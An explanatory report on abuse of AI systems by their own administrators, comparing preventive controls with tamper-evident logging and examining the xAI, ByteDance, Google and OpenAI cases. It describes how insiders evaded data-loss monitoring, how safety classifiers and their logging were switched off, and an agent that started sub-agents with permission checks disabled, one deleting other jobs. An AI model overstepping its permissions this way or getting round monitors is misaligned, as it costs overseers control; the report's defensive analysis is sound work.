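# Abuse of AI systems by their own administrators: prevention compared with deterrence through tamper-evident records

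## Who administers an AI system, and what counts as abuse?

Every company that runs an AI system, such as a chatbot, has administrators, or privileged users, who can do things to it that ordinary users cannot. They can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, retrain its model, copy the model's files or read what customers have typed. They need these powers for their work, but they can also use them for purposes the company never approved. Security specialists call the general problem insider threat, and it is much older than AI. An organisation can try to prevent abuse by stopping it before it takes effect, or deter it by keeping a record that administrators cannot secretly change and relying on their fear of discovery.

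Suppose an engineer maintains a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users do not normally see. At two o'clock on a Sunday morning, the engineer logs in with valid credentials and adds a sentence telling the chatbot to recommend a firm in which the engineer owns shares. The sentence shapes every conversation until the engineer deletes it early on Monday. This example is invented, but a real night-time edit took place in May 2025, when someone at xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, at about 3:15 in the morning and bypassed the review process, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

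The software could have stopped the engineer by holding back the new sentence until a colleague approved it. Withholding permission to change the live prompt is a less plausible safeguard, because changing the prompt is the engineer's job. To prove the edit afterwards, the company would need a record that the software wrote when the edit was made, showing the old text, the new text, the time and the account. That record would have to be stored where the engineer could not erase it on Monday along with the sentence.

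### The administrators and their powers

In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as a person authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. By granting that authority, an organisation trusts the person, whether or not they deserve it.

At most companies, administrators look after servers and databases. An AI developer has these administrators too, along with others whose powers come from their access to the model itself.

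| Administrator | What the job requires | What the same access permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Storing the weights and loading them onto the machines that run the model | Copying the model and taking it out of the company |
| Training engineer | Choosing the data and code from which the model learns | Planting a hidden behaviour, or training away the model's refusals |
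| Editor of the system prompt and safety filters | Adjusting the chatbot's instructions and the screening of harmful requests | Changing what every user sees, or switching the screening off |
| User of a helpful-only model | Testing what the model can do when it does not refuse | Getting help that the public version would withhold |
| Account manager | Creating accounts, granting and withdrawing permissions | Giving any of these powers to an accomplice or to a second account |
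| Log manager | Storing records of users' conversations and of colleagues' actions | Reading private conversations, or removing the traces of an abuse |

Some of this damage is easy to reverse. Once the company knows that a system prompt is wrong, it can restore the correct text in a minute, though it cannot recall the answers that users have already read. It cannot undo the copying of model weights, because whoever copied them still has the model. The research organisation RAND wrote in a 2024 report on securing model weights that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) add in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the thief can also train away the safety measures. A single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for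 the field.

Sabotage of training may leave nothing missing or visibly broken. Delaney and colleagues list the places where an insider could interfere, including the artificially generated training data, the environments in which a model learns by trial and error, and the tests meant to catch faults. The effects could build up from one generation of models to the next. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models, describes a related possibility, the insertion of a trigger, which is an input that sets off behaviour the model otherwise never shows. An insider who already has access to the training data could plant a trigger without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need.

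A helpful-only model is an internal version without the safety training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. Developers have good reasons to keep one. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used a helpful-only version of its Mythos Preview model to test how far the model helps people with laboratory protocols in virology, because refusals would have hidden the answer. But an employee can abuse a helpful-only model just by talking to it, without altering or copying it, and from the outside the conversation may look much like a colleague's legitimate test. The employee may also have access to a stronger model than any on the market. Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this position "privileged access" and notes that an internal system may run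 with different safeguards and permissions from its public counterpart.

Account managers and log managers hold power over everyone else in the table. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) describes a log for computer systems designed with such people in mind. The adversary may be an insider with high-level access who can act without leaving an entry or rewrite the entries later. At a small company, one engineer may well hold all six roles, and would then both edit the prompt and look after the evidence of that edit.

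A single count of "people with access" is therefore not very informative. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators separate approximate counts of the people who can only query an internal model, those who can retrain it, those who can access its weights, and those who have access to versions with reduced safety filters. They would also count access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might easily forget to guard.

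### What counts as insider abuse

NIST defines *insider* in two ways. The first definition is neutral and covers any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources. The second covers only those who use their access "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". Insider abuse is the conduct described in the second definition, in which someone uses legitimately granted access for a purpose the organisation has not approved.

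An administrator abuses an AI system by using their access in ways that were not approved, whether or not this causes harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, instead bases its definition on harm to the organisation, intended or not. That definition suits sabotage and theft, but it fits less well when an administrator reads a former partner's conversations with the chatbot and tells nobody, since the company may never lose anything by it. This is still abuse because the access was not approved.

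The same test gives an awkward result if the chief executive, through the ordinary channels, orders the addition of the sentence recommending the engineer's favourite firm. Users receive the same slanted advice, but nobody has abused an insider's access, because the organisation approved the purpose. Any wrong would be a matter for regulators, customers or shareholders. The test also depends on the organisation having decided what the access is for. If a company has never decided who may change the system prompt and why, an engineer can claim with some justification that the edit broke no rule.

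Outside attack is, at least in principle, the easiest thing to distinguish from insider abuse, because an outside attacker has no permission and must break in. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies lessons from personnel security to AI, explains that insiders are better placed because they have the organisation's trust and legitimate access to valuable things, they understand its security arrangements, and some have authority over colleagues. An insider who works with an outsider, for money or for a foreign government, is still an insider. Contractors and vendors' technicians are also insiders if the company has given them access.

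Stolen credentials can make an outsider look like an insider. If a criminal tricks the engineer into giving up a password and uses it to edit the prompt, the log shows the same account and the same change as if the engineer had made the edit. Attribution therefore has to show which person acted, not merely which account. A person with authorized access can also be using a false identity. *AI Security Priorities* describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs at US companies. Such an operative counts as an insider because the employer did grant them access, but the name in the personnel file belongs to someone else.

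Honest error is the most common innocent explanation for a suspicious change. For example, an engineer might paste an experimental prompt into the live system instead of the test system, making the chatbot behave oddly for an hour. CISA calls this accidental and distinguishes it from negligence, where the person knows the rules and ignores them. Martin and Mercer reserve "intentional" for an insider who acts deliberately, knowing the act to be illicit and potentially harmful. Insider abuse requires at least knowing that the organisation has not approved the purpose. Negligence can closely resemble abuse. An engineer who skips the review at night to repair a broken chatbot uses forbidden means for an approved purpose. The company may well discipline the engineer for breaching procedure, but the breach isn't abuse in the sense above.

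Martin and Mercer go further and apply the word "insider" to AI systems as well as to people. Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaviour by the models themselves as a separate threat with its own evidence, which is more useful when the aim is to find a person accountable for an act. Even then, if engineers let AI agents work under the engineers' accounts, a log entry may record something that no person chose to do.

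### Prevention, detection, deterrence and accountability

A preventive control stops an act before it takes effect. In the opening example, two-person approval would be such a control. The software would hold the engineer's sentence until a colleague approved it, and if the colleague declined, no user would read the recommendation.

Detection means noticing an act while it is under way or afterwards. A program that compares the live prompt with the last approved version every ten minutes would raise the alarm by ten past two, when some users have already had the slanted answer. Most insider incidents probably take far longer to deal with. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports an average of 81 days to contain one, based on research cited in CISA's updated guide. The figure is not specific to AI companies. A delay of 81 days is tolerable for some acts but far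 too long if someone has copied the model's weights.

Deterrence leaves the engineer able to make the edit but influences the decision to make it. An engineer who knows that a colleague reviews every prompt change on Monday morning, and who expects to be fired for this one, may decide against it. Because deterrence depends on that expectation, a log that the company keeps secret from its engineers can help detect abuse without deterring anyone.

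Accountability is the ability to tie an act to a person who must answer for it. If the whole prompt team shares one account, the comparison program can find the new sentence and everyone can agree that it is an abuse, but the company still cannot tell which of the eight team members added it. NIST defines accountability as the goal of tracing actions uniquely to an "entity", and says this supports deterrence, intrusion detection and legal action, among other things. But an entity may be an account or a piece of software. An older definition in the same glossary refers to individuals "who may then be held responsible", and this is the definition that matters for punishment.

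Delaney and colleagues sort their evidence on insiders under means, motive and opportunity. Requiring approval by several people is a preventive control that removes opportunity, while deterrence acts on motive. Deterrence is therefore least useful against someone who is not deterred by punishment, such as an agent of a foreign state who expects to be abroad before anyone reads the log. Such a person is also hard to stop with preventive controls. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading developers have acknowledged that their present defences cannot stop sophisticated insiders.

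### Hashes, signatures and what "tamper-evident" means

Two cryptographic tools make it possible to keep a record that its keeper cannot secretly revise. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the system prompt produces a different string. Under the definition in NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry, it must be computationally infeasible to find an input that yields a string chosen beforehand, or two different inputs that yield the same string. Anyone who recorded the prompt's fingerprint on Friday can therefore compare it with Sunday's to tell whether the prompt has changed, but not who changed it.

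A digital signature identifies the key used to sign data, but not necessarily the person who used it. The signer creates the signature with a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if the data have changed since signing. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the security of the system depends on keeping the private key secret, so a thief who copies an engineer's key can sign as that engineer.

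A log that combines these tools, usually in a hash chain or a Merkle tree, is tamper-evident but not necessarily tamper-resistant. NIST's *Tamper resistant* entry describes a process that makes alteration difficult or costly. Crosby and Wallach write that this may be impossible when the person in charge of the log is the adversary, and that it is impractical to stop that person from destroying or altering digital records they control. They aim instead to make any such change detectable. If the Sunday engineer also runs the log, the entry about the prompt may disappear, and a colleague who checks the log will find that something is missing but not necessarily what it was.

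Crosby and Wallach state that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, and their design assumes at least one auditor whom the insider cannot corrupt. Their guarantee covers an event only once it has entered the log correctly. If an administrator makes a chatbot give wrong advice, even a perfect log does not undo that for the users who received it. An organisation that runs an AI system must therefore decide which acts no single administrator should be able to complete, and for which acts it is enough that the administrator cannot hide them afterwards.

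## What have insiders done to AI companies so far?

Only a few cases of insiders acting against AI companies are publicly known, and four are documented well enough to examine. At xAI someone changed a chatbot's system prompt, at ByteDance an intern allegedly disrupted a model's training, and at Google an engineer copied confidential designs. All three relied on access that came with a job. An OpenAI engineer, by contrast, is charged with hiding a recorder in a meeting room, which requires no special power over an AI system.

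### xAI: two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025 Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk, the head of xAI, and President Trump spread misinformation. According to Engadget, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a rogue employee had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt.

It happened again three months later, on 14 May. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and received an explanation of the theory and of an anti-apartheid song. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company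 attributed these replies to an employee's unauthorized change, and blamed the same change for a later answer in which Grok doubted that six million Jews died in the Holocaust.

Whoever made the May change had enough access to alter the live prompt. xAI has not explained whether the review this person bypassed was a step that employees were supposed to take but could skip, or one that the software enforced but somebody could switch off. The February change had already reached users without approval, so the company had three months' warning that its process could fail.

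xAI evidently had some record of the May change, because it could give the time of the edit as "3:15 AM PST". Taken literally, that is 4:15 AM in California, which is on daylight time in May, so the exact hour is slightly uncertain. xAI described the new text only as directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". It published no log entry, and outsiders cannot check whether the underlying log is intact. Platformer reported that someone deleted many of Grok's replies on X within hours, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted its explanation.

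xAI did not name anyone responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said it had investigated thoroughly and reversed the change. Any discipline that followed has stayed private. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and staff a team around the clock to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. Publishing the prompts would give outsiders a partial record of later changes.

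Outsiders still cannot tell whether a rogue employee made these changes or someone senior ordered them. The February edit shielded the company's head from criticism, which suggests the order may have come from above, though an employee eager to please might have made it unasked. If someone at the top ordered the changes, they were not insider abuse. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* said that the company's explanation left "more questions". Naming the account that made each change would not have answered all of them, because a prompt's edit history does not record spoken instructions.

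### ByteDance: an intern and a training project

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of sabotaging the training of an AI model. ByteDance says Tian tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August.

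The story became public only in October, through posts on Chinese social media that described a much larger incident. According to the posts, a trainee had injected code into a cluster of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and altered the parameters of the models there. Fortune (2024) relayed an alleged cost of up to $10 million and a claim that the culprit attended meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless". According to other rumours, thousands of processors were put out of action.

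ByteDance confirmed that it dismissed the intern for malicious interference, but it rejected claims that the damage involved millions of dollars and thousands of processors, as Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* noted. It said the interference affected one research project in its commercialisation technology team and no official project or other business. ByteDance therefore acknowledges only the disruption of a single project over about two months. The company had reasons to play down the breach, the anonymous posters had reasons to exaggerate it, and no independent investigator has published a figure that would settle the matter.

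In November 2024 a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against a former intern. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) observed that Chinese companies often sue employees but rarely sue an intern or seek so much. The sum is ByteDance's claim, not a court's measure of its loss. Press coverage from late 2024 describes the filing but no judgment, so the accusation remains unproven.

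Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reported that in December 2024, after Tian's dismissal, an image generation paper with him as first author won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and that ByteDance's commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University. He was evidently a capable researcher doing work the company valued, and someone in that position needs to be able to change training code.

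The public accounts give much less detail about how ByteDance traced the interference to him. A training run can fail for many innocent reasons, such as a bug, a faulty chip or poorly chosen settings, so to prove sabotage, an employer needs to show which lines of code changed, when, and from whose account. If ByteDance has such a record, it belongs in the court file.

### Google: Linwei Ding and the designs of the data centres

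Only the Google case has gone through a full trial, and it is by far the best documented. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that makes graphics processors run efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centres, so Google gave him access to confidential material on the hardware and software there. The dates and methods that follow come mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which set out the prosecution's allegations before the trial.

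Ding began uploading the contents of Google's files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied them into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. This helped him evade Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs certain transfers out of the network, presumably because the new PDFs no longer looked like the original documents.

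Meanwhile, in June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted every copy. He did not mention the files he had taken in 2022 and 2023. According to the US Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on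 26 December, so the download came after the affidavit.

Google logged employees' activity on its network, so it had a record of the earlier uploads all along. Automated tools and human analysts also regularly checked login and badge data for signs of malicious activity. Yet nobody found the earlier uploads until about 29 December, when Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks before. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, which revealed a year of uploads. The search came nineteen months after the first upload and three weeks after the interview, when it would have contradicted what he said.

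Ding did not need to alter a log to do any of this. Prosecutors described disguised files, a false affidavit and a borrowed badge, none of which altered Google's records. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed him sooner, because Google's problem was that nobody checked its logs for the right things.

Google's door system registered scans of Ding's card at his US office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. Investigators reviewed footage from the entrance and saw another employee holding the card. That employee told Google that Ding had asked for periodic scans so that he would appear to be working from the office. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identified the helper as a former intern of Ding's. The door log recorded the card scans accurately, but anyone who used it to locate Ding would have been misled.

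The original indictment of March 2024 alleged that he took more than 500 files, and the indictment of February 2025 put the number at more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors treated 105 documents as trade secrets. These covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that connects thousands of chips into one supercomputer, not the weights of a finished model.

Ding's lawyers disputed how well Google had guarded the trade secrets, saying that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company labelled its confidential material incoherently. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the subject had access to the trade secrets. On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

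On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of that verdict, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The logs could establish what Ding uploaded and when, but not for whom. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as noting that no evidence at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

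On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he was also fined $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that publicity alone would deter others. Chhabria disagreed, saying a sentence without custody was "hard to swallow" given the seriousness of the crime and the need for deterrence. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

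### OpenAI: a recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him. He denies the charge, and no court has ruled on it.

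The conduct that OpenAI and the prosecutors describe is not administrator abuse. Alfozan had worked for the company since July 2025, in its product team according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. Prosecutors say he had no permission to use the room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Even a carefully protected log of changes to prompts, models and permissions would not have recorded a microphone behind a television.

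The main evidence came from people and cameras. The room had no security camera when the device was placed there, around 28 September, but cameras elsewhere in the office had repeatedly filmed Alfozan near the room that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the complaint, states that on 5 October this camera filmed him coming in and apparently checking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI also said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and trace its origin.

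Software records were supporting evidence. Investigators say that between mid-August and mid-September Alfozan used an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and their bookings, including where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reported that they also cite a chatbot account linked to his wife, in which someone asked how to "build a continuous audio recorder" and encrypt its memory card. Employees ordinarily ask about room bookings, so those questions became suspicious only after someone found the recorder. The link to his wife's account doesn't establish who typed the chatbot question.

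Prosecutors have suggested links to Saudi Arabia, where Alfozan is a citizen. They cited his frequent messages with a member of the royal family who, they say, was recruiting him for an AI project there. They also pointed to electronic devices in his home, which his lawyers say monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*).

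Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, after the Saudi consulate offered to pay the bond and Tse doubted that Alfozan would be risking anything of his own. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

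### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access | Control that failed or was missing | Known record | Person identified | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, 2025 | Could change Grok's live prompt | Review process, which someone bypassed | Time of the May change; no published log | None publicly | New checks, public prompts, constant monitoring |
| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Could change the code of a training project | Unclear | Unclear | Tian Keyu | Dismissal; lawsuit for 8 million yuan |
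| Google, 2022–2023 | Could read confidential designs | Data loss prevention, which Ding evaded | Network logs, which Google searched late; door footage | Linwei Ding | A year in prison less one day; appeal pending |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Ordinary employee's access to the office and internal tools | No camera in the room | The device, office footage, queries to an internal tool | Abdulrahman Alfozan | Dismissal; one criminal charge; release on bond |

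Four cases are far too few to show how often insiders abuse AI systems, and they are not a fair sample, because each involved something the company could not keep private. Grok's users could read the strange replies, news of the ByteDance dismissal leaked onto social media, and the Google and OpenAI cases led to criminal charges. If an administrator reads a former partner's conversations or uses a helpful-only model for a private project, the abuse does not become public in these ways. A company that catches the administrator can dismiss them quietly and has little reason to announce it.

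None of the four cases involves those abuses or the theft of a model's weights. Such incidents may be rare, companies may have dealt with them privately, or nobody may have noticed them. The public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. Even Google, with extensive logging and a staff of analysts, took nineteen months to notice what one of its engineers was doing.

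## Why can access controls not stop a legitimate administrator?

Google let Linwei Ding read confidential designs because his work depended on them. Withdrawing that access would have prevented the theft but also stopped him from doing his job. Access controls, the rules and software that determine who may open, change or copy what in a computer system, work best against people who have no legitimate reason to use the system. An administrator already has permission. *Insight into Insiders and IT*, a 2018 survey of research on insiders by Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, cites the security researcher Matt Bishop's definition of an insider as a trusted entity "given the power to violate one or more rules" of a security policy.

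The argument that access controls cannot stop such a person has several steps, and some are weaker than they look.

### Permission and purpose

When the engineer in the opening example saves a new system prompt, the software checks who is logged in and whether that account may edit the prompt. The account passes both checks on Sunday night, as it would on a working day. The engineer uses the same command to insert a plug for their own investment as to correct a spelling mistake. The reason for the edit is different, but the software cannot observe it.

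*Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (2019) traces the difficulty to traditional access control's assumption that anyone who has logged in properly and holds the right permission should get what they ask for. *Function-Based Access Control (FBAC)* (2016) gives the example of Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who used her own credentials to obtain the classified files she leaked. The Defense Department's access was later cut, but the paper does not accept this as a remedy. Such a cut also takes files away from analysts who need them.

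More detailed rules help a little. *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control* (2023) describes attribute-based access control, in which software decides whether to allow a request based on facts about the user, the thing requested and the circumstances. A company could use it to refuse prompt edits at night or from an unfamiliar laptop, which might have stopped the 3:15 edit at xAI. But an engineer who knows the rule can wait until working hours, and the rule would also lock out an honest colleague who needs to repair the chatbot on Saturday night.

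The company can also require a reason for each edit. A dishonest engineer will type a false one, which an investigator can check later, but this doesn't stop the edit. Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) wrote in *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* that violations of access policy persist despite training and sanctions, and that other remedies are most needed in systems that give broad access to data.

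Access controls can stop an administrator's abuse if permissions are narrow enough that the abuse requires a different command from routine work. *Function-Based Access Control* calls for mechanisms that let authorised people perform the operations they need on confidential information without having full access to it. At an AI company, an engineer who checks a model's answers could be allowed to send it questions but not to open the files that hold its weights. Access controls could then refuse an attempt to copy the weights.

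The argument from purpose is therefore strongest where the job and the abuse involve the same act, such as editing a prompt or choosing training data. A support engineer investigating a complaint opens the same conversation that a jealous former partner would want to read. The argument is weaker for taking model weights home, because hardly anyone's job requires it.

### Who controls the people who run the controls?

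Someone has to set the permissions, and that person can usually change their own. If the company appoints a supervisor to approve those changes, the approvals pass through software that another administrator maintains, so each new supervisor shifts the problem to someone else.

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the outside workers who rate and correct the models' answers, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their warnings, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog rud.is's reading of the company's disclosures. Anthropic presented this as a gap it had failed to notice, and nobody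 has alleged sabotage. But a malicious administrator in charge of that setting could have disabled both the safeguard and the log of its warnings.

In practice, the regress stops because two administrators can check each other. If the account manager cannot alter the logs and the log manager cannot grant permissions, each can expose the other, and nobody needs authority over both. An abuser then needs an accomplice, and a colleague asked to take part may report it. An outside auditor can also help, provided the company's administrators cannot change what the auditor sees.

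This arrangement fails if the two people collude or if a superior pressures both. It also requires two people, which a small company may not have. Some of the administrators may also work for other companies. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms among the places where customers can use its main models. Each platform has administrators whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises, so at some point it relies on a contract with another company. An organisation always has to trust somebody, but it can choose how many trusted people would have to betray it at the same time.

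### Access that skips the rules

A company needs powerful emergency access that skips the usual approvals, because being unable to act in an emergency would endanger its users. For example, a chatbot might start recommending a dangerous dose of medicine while the colleague who must approve prompt changes is asleep. Or the approval software itself might break, so that nobody can approve its repair. But an insider can misuse emergency access, and can even cause the emergency.

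But most emergencies call for only a few powers. The night engineer can stop the dangerous advice by restoring the last approved prompt or switching the chatbot off, without having the power to write new instructions. Some faults need new code at once, so a company can't restrict every emergency power this tightly, but it is hard to imagine an emergency that requires copying the model's weights outside the company.

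Exceptions also tend to outlast the reasons for them. In another incident that rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other computing jobs. A malicious employee could have exploited the same shortcut. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the shortcut, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

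### Spotting the guilty in advance

If administrators must have dangerous powers, a company might try to keep those powers from people who will abuse them, partly through background checks before hiring. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after joining, so there was often nothing for a check to find. They add that the evidence for many established personnel security practices is limited. Delaney and colleagues believe that even world-class vetting cannot eliminate the risk, and they single out foreign agents as hard to catch.

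The company could instead monitor its staff continuously for signs of trouble. Suppose it has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. On average, it would flag 4.5 malicious staff and about 50 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Innocent | 49.95 | 4,945.05 | 4,995 |
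| All staff | 54.45 | 4,945.55 | 5,000 |

The detector flags about 54 people, of whom 4 or 5 are guilty, so a flagged person has only about an 8% chance of being malicious. The detector isn't especially poor, but innocent staff outnumber malicious staff by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false alarm rate flags far more innocent people than guilty ones. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Even then, if the detector's misses are independent, it has only a 59% chance of catching all five malicious people.

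Nobody knows how many malicious people work at an AI company, and the share of flagged people who are guilty depends heavily on that number. If 50 of the 5,000 were malicious, nearly half of those flagged would be guilty, but if only one were, the share would be below 2%. If the company ran the test every month and the errors were independent, it would flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. The errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who work at night or quarrel with their managers, so fewer people would come under suspicion but they would be under suspicion almost permanently.

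Detection is still useful despite these numbers, because a flag can be a reason to look more closely. A second, independent check as accurate as the first would leave about 4 guilty people and, on average, 0.5 innocent people. But the second check must rest on different evidence, such as what someone copied rather than their mood or working hours. Investigators can find such evidence once an abuse has begun, whereas a company that wants to withhold access beforehand has only the prediction. If it fired or demoted all 54 people, it would treat about 50 of them unjustly.

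People can also disagree about what counts as malicious. Homoliak and colleagues count whistle-blowers as malicious insiders for classification purposes, but acknowledge that they may act out of loyalty to society. A detector built from past cases would tend to flag whistle-blowers as well as thieves.

### What AI adds

Much of this also applies to a bank or a hospital. AI makes the abuse more dangerous, partly because an administrator can reach every user with one line in a prompt and does not have to persuade or bribe the staff who would otherwise give the advice.

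An AI company's most valuable product may fit on a portable drive. Anthropic describes its model weights as multi-terabyte files, and ordinary consumer drives can hold several terabytes. The weights normally sit in a data centre, so a thief needs physical access or a network connection. Copying two terabytes over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. Capping the link at a thousandth of that speed would stretch the copying to more than 18 days, which would give staff time to notice if someone were monitoring it.

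The stronger models that insiders use may never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and wrote that it had no current plans to release it, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its lead depends on the measure. According to the newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of progress on a general index of capability. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, then the company's strongest model available to selected outsiders.

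Access without the usual safeguards can extend well beyond a few trusted researchers. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, worked on the platforms that lacked the biological classifiers and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to rud.is. This is reassuring, but the search covered only those transcripts and relied on another AI model to flag suspicious ones.

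Delaney and colleagues account for this extra capability in their framework, which sorts the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. An insider's means are the person's own skills and resources plus the help that the internal model gives. To measure that help, they recommend experiments that compare the internal model with public ones on tasks relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They would also test whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. A developer need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what public tools already allow.

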